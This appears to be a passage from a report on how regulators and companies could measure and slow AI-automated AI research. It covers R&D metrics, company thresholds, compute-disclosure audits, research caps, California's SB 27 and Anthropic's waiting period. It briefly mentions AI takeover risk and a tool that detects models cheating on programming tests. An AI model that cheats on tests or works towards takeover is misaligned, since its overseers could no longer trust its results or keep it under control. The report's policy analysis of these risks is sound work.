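Regulators could estimate r, which indicates whether progress can become self-reinforcing, from several of these metrics together. Staff numbers and internal AI use show how fast research input is growing, and the fifth metric shows how fast efficiency is growing. Outsiders currently can't make this estimate for any leading company.

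Chan and colleagues warn that most of the metrics record automation that has already happened. The metrics could also miss a sudden change. If AI does nearly all research tasks but people still choose the overall direction, progress may depend on how fast people can make those choices. Automating this last task would barely change the metrics, but it could speed up progress dramatically.

Companies also have reasons not to publish the figures. Competitors could learn a lot from them, and a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Averages would protect the companies but could hide the leader's figure, which is the most important. If the compute needed falls threefold at two companies and twelvefold at a third, the geometric mean is a fall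 of about 4.8×, less than half the leader's.

### The companies' own thresholds

Some companies' safety policies already include a threshold for AI research. According to Cotra, the version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 considers the threshold met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must plausibly be due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

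A threshold based on the pace of progress has one clear advantage over a test of research skills, which can't measure further improvement once models reach the top score. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in August, but with less confidence, and that its best task-based tests no longer had room for higher scores.

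In early November, Anthropic said in the registration document for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on the policy and on METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. On METR's figures, the answer depends largely on how the second condition is read. If AI has to double the pace by itself, Anthropic falls short, because AI has raised the pace only from 15 points a year to 26, or 1.7×. If a doubling only has to be mostly due to AI, as the word "plausibly" suggests, Anthropic is at or extremely close to the threshold.

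Extra chips for experiments make this harder to settle. Anthropic could cite them as growth in another input, even if it bought them because of AI. The policy, as Cotra describes it, doesn't seem to resolve such cases.

In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, even though they had plausibly crossed the threshold. METR describes the threshold as an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low.

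METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report along similar lines. Outside review can therefore influence what a company publishes, at least when the company cooperates.

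OpenAI's threshold concerns how much AI helps each researcher. As Chan and colleagues described it in March, a model reaches the "High" level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI could cross this threshold well before it would cross Anthropic's. If the assistants double research labour, and labour and experiment compute are equally important, efficiency grows about 1.4 times as fast. If efficiency and training compute previously contributed equally to progress, overall progress is then only about 1.2 times as fast.

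Google DeepMind has separate levels for models that could accelerate machine learning research and models that could automate it. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a 31% chance, approximately, that Google DeepMind will report by the end of 2027 that a model has reached either level.

The three companies could have equally capable models and still differ on whether they had crossed their thresholds, because one threshold is based on the pace of progress, another on the help researchers get, and the third on what a model could do. None of the thresholds measures how far the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. Each company also decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold.

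### Accounting for every chip-hour

A more detailed proposal would have companies account for all their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call it "verified compute allocation disclosure". It has four steps.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also records the code and datasets, which agent started the job, and which further jobs and agents it started. An auditor can then trace the chain from an AI agent to the experiments it launched. For jobs that run a finished model, the log records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training. The log also includes the text itself unless the customer's terms forbid keeping it.

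In the second step, the company converts different chips to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, testing better methods, preparing data and running AI agents that help with any of this. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle because of spare chips, breakdowns or new equipment that isn't running yet.

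In the third step, the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an explanation of its methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classified as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category was mislabelled, the chance that the sample would include at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only a hundredth was mislabelled, the chance would be 26%.

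Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements have consequences, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Later, companies could include it in financial reports, or the law could require it directly.

They illustrate the scheme with an invented company, before and after it moves most of its compute away from capabilities research.

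| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with output also used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen think the basic scheme is not reliable enough to verify such a slowdown, because a limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even under a limit. That may be accurate enough to show a large shift in how a company uses its chips, but not to rule out a single training run. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could leave 60,000 unaccounted for. At 40% of top speed, these would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in a month, six times the European threshold.

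Some research is also hard to categorise. A safety team might build a tool that detects when a model cheats on programming tests, but training with this tool could also make the model a better programmer. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that they can't give a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They worry especially about misclassified research and compute outside the company, partly because the numbers can drift in the company's favour without anyone intending to deceive.

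### What a cap on research might achieve

With verified disclosures, companies or governments could limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal and think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

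The research production function gives a rough check on their estimate. In the example, capabilities research initially uses 66% of compute, so a 15% cap cuts its compute 4.4-fold. If the exponent for experiment compute is 0.45, as in Tadepalli's calculation, and labour stays the same, research goes about half as fast. A delay of around a year is therefore plausible if the explosion would otherwise be about a year away. If AI does most of the research, the cap also reduces the supply of labour, and the slowdown could approach 4.4-fold.

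However, a cap on a share becomes weaker as the total grows. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, 15% of the total after one year equals 60% of the original total. After about 13 months, capabilities research has as much compute as it had before the cap. More efficient experiments would shorten that time. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the absolute amount. An absolute limit needs a fixed unit of compute and raises the same difficulty as a fixed compute threshold.

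### California's SB 27

California may become the first place to write such a cap into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* names the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill's main provisions in *Analyzing SB 27*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they list many weaknesses. From 1 April 2027, the largest developers could use at most a set percentage of their compute for research on frontier AI, including training, experiments and AI agents. They would also have to wait a set time before using a new frontier model in this research. The bill doesn't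 yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

During the waiting period, the developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. But it couldn't use the model to automate its own frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. The period runs from the developer's last change to the model's parameters, so further training restarts it.

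From July 2027, California's emergency services office could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. Developers would also publish regular reports on what their models can do, how they divide their compute and how much their staff think AI speeds up their work. These reports would cover several of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose.

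The cap and the waiting period apply only to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, including both compute and pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

A company that meets only one condition is exempt. The start-up that rented an AI researcher in the earlier example meets neither. Large companies could also be exempt. Lifland and colleagues report that only research on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion, so if a company spends $3 billion on research but $2.2 billion of it goes to smaller models, only $800 million counts.

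Even a developer that the bill covers could use smaller models freely, since the waiting period applies only to models above 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues consider this one of the bill's two main problems. A new model just below that limit can match an older one that took more compute, and the longer the waiting period, the larger that older model can be. The table shows the largest older model it could match if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3, 9 or 60 each year.

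| Waiting period | 3× a year | 9× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.04 × 10^25 | 1.09 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 3 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 6 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 12 months | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |

Lifland and colleagues think efficiency is probably already rising fast enough for new small models to beat the older models that developers could use after a wait of several months. With a six-month wait, the table supports this only if those older models took less than about 8 × 10^25 operations, and the leading companies don't publish their figures. But a model for AI research doesn't have to match an older flagship at everything. The developer could also distil its newest flagship into a small model, and it is unclear whether the waiting period would prevent this.

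Lifland and colleagues recommend removing the exemption, which would close this gap. If the exemption stays, a law meant to slow automated research would give companies a new reason to look for methods that work below 10^25 operations.

### Measuring and enforcing the cap

SB 27 would let each developer choose how to count its operations, which creates another way around the cap. Suppose research takes 30 of a company's 100 units of compute when it counts every chip the same way. If the company then rates the chips that serve customers at their 8-bit speed, which is about twice as high, the total rises to 170 units. Research still takes 30 units, but its reported share falls from 30% to about 18%.

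The bill doesn't require independent verification of the compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Until then, the regulator would have no power to conduct its own audits. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill doesn't yet give the percentage.

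A companion bill, AB 1, would lower the threshold in SB 53 from 10^26 operations to 10^25, place independent evaluators inside companies and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The evaluators may do more than the lower threshold to detect efficiency gains, since they could see the research before a training run begins.

Mowshowitz endorses both bills but would not have supported one like SB 27 a year ago, because he would have feared that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed the bills, though one at OpenAI has doubts about limiting compute by percentage. Congress could still override the bills. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a draft federal law, not yet formally introduced, would block state laws on AI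 model development for three years.

### Fourteen days at Anthropic

Anthropic has started waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced the waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called it an experiment.

A fixed wait slows progress more when new models arrive more often. If Anthropic has a better model ready for its researchers every 60 days, waiting 14 days each time makes the cycle about 23% longer. If automated research shortens the cycle to 14 days, the same wait doubles it. Lifland and colleagues expect SB 27's compute cap to slow progress immediately, whereas its waiting period would matter more once AI does all the research.

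Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) models this delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is roughly right, delaying a large training run achieves little by itself, because the company can keep finding better methods and use them when training begins.

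### Methods that leave the laboratory

All these proposals focus on a few large companies, which makes monitoring practical. These companies also have the chips to test whether a method still works in a large training run, so they are likely to discover the most valuable scale-dependent innovations. But Barnett estimates that a single server is enough to develop many useful methods. A university or start-up with that much hardware would be far below any of the proposed limits.

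Methods discovered in a large laboratory also spread to developers that nobody monitors, and customers can use the laboratory's models for their own research. Under SB 27, a start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without a waiting period, and this use wouldn't count towards the large developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the large developer. It would be just as serious for compute thresholds if the start-up kept the results and used them to train a capable model with fewer than 10^25 operations.

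Monitoring the large laboratories could still give regulators time to respond before a new method spreads. Suppose one laboratory reports a method that cuts the compute needed tenfold, and other developers take three to seven months to catch up, roughly the current lag of open-weight models. The European Commission might have time to revise its guidelines or designate a particular model as a systemic risk, but a delegated act would probably take longer. The Commission would also need to know about the tenfold saving, because a compute disclosure would show only how many chip-hours the laboratory had spent looking for it.

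Efficiency figures are what companies most want to keep secret. According to METR, some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Anthropic's wish not to speed up other developers is also a safety argument for secrecy, because a public report of a large efficiency gain encourages competitors to look for it. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce this danger, but the public would then have to rely on the regulator's judgement, as it now relies on METR's.

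METR could examine Anthropic's research only because the company agreed. A voluntary scheme may therefore cover only the companies most willing to cooperate. Dean and Larsen hope that disclosure would start a "race to the top", in which companies slow down because they can verify that their competitors have done so too. This might work among a few large companies that all fear the same danger, but a smaller developer trying to catch up has more to gain from continuing while the large companies slow down.
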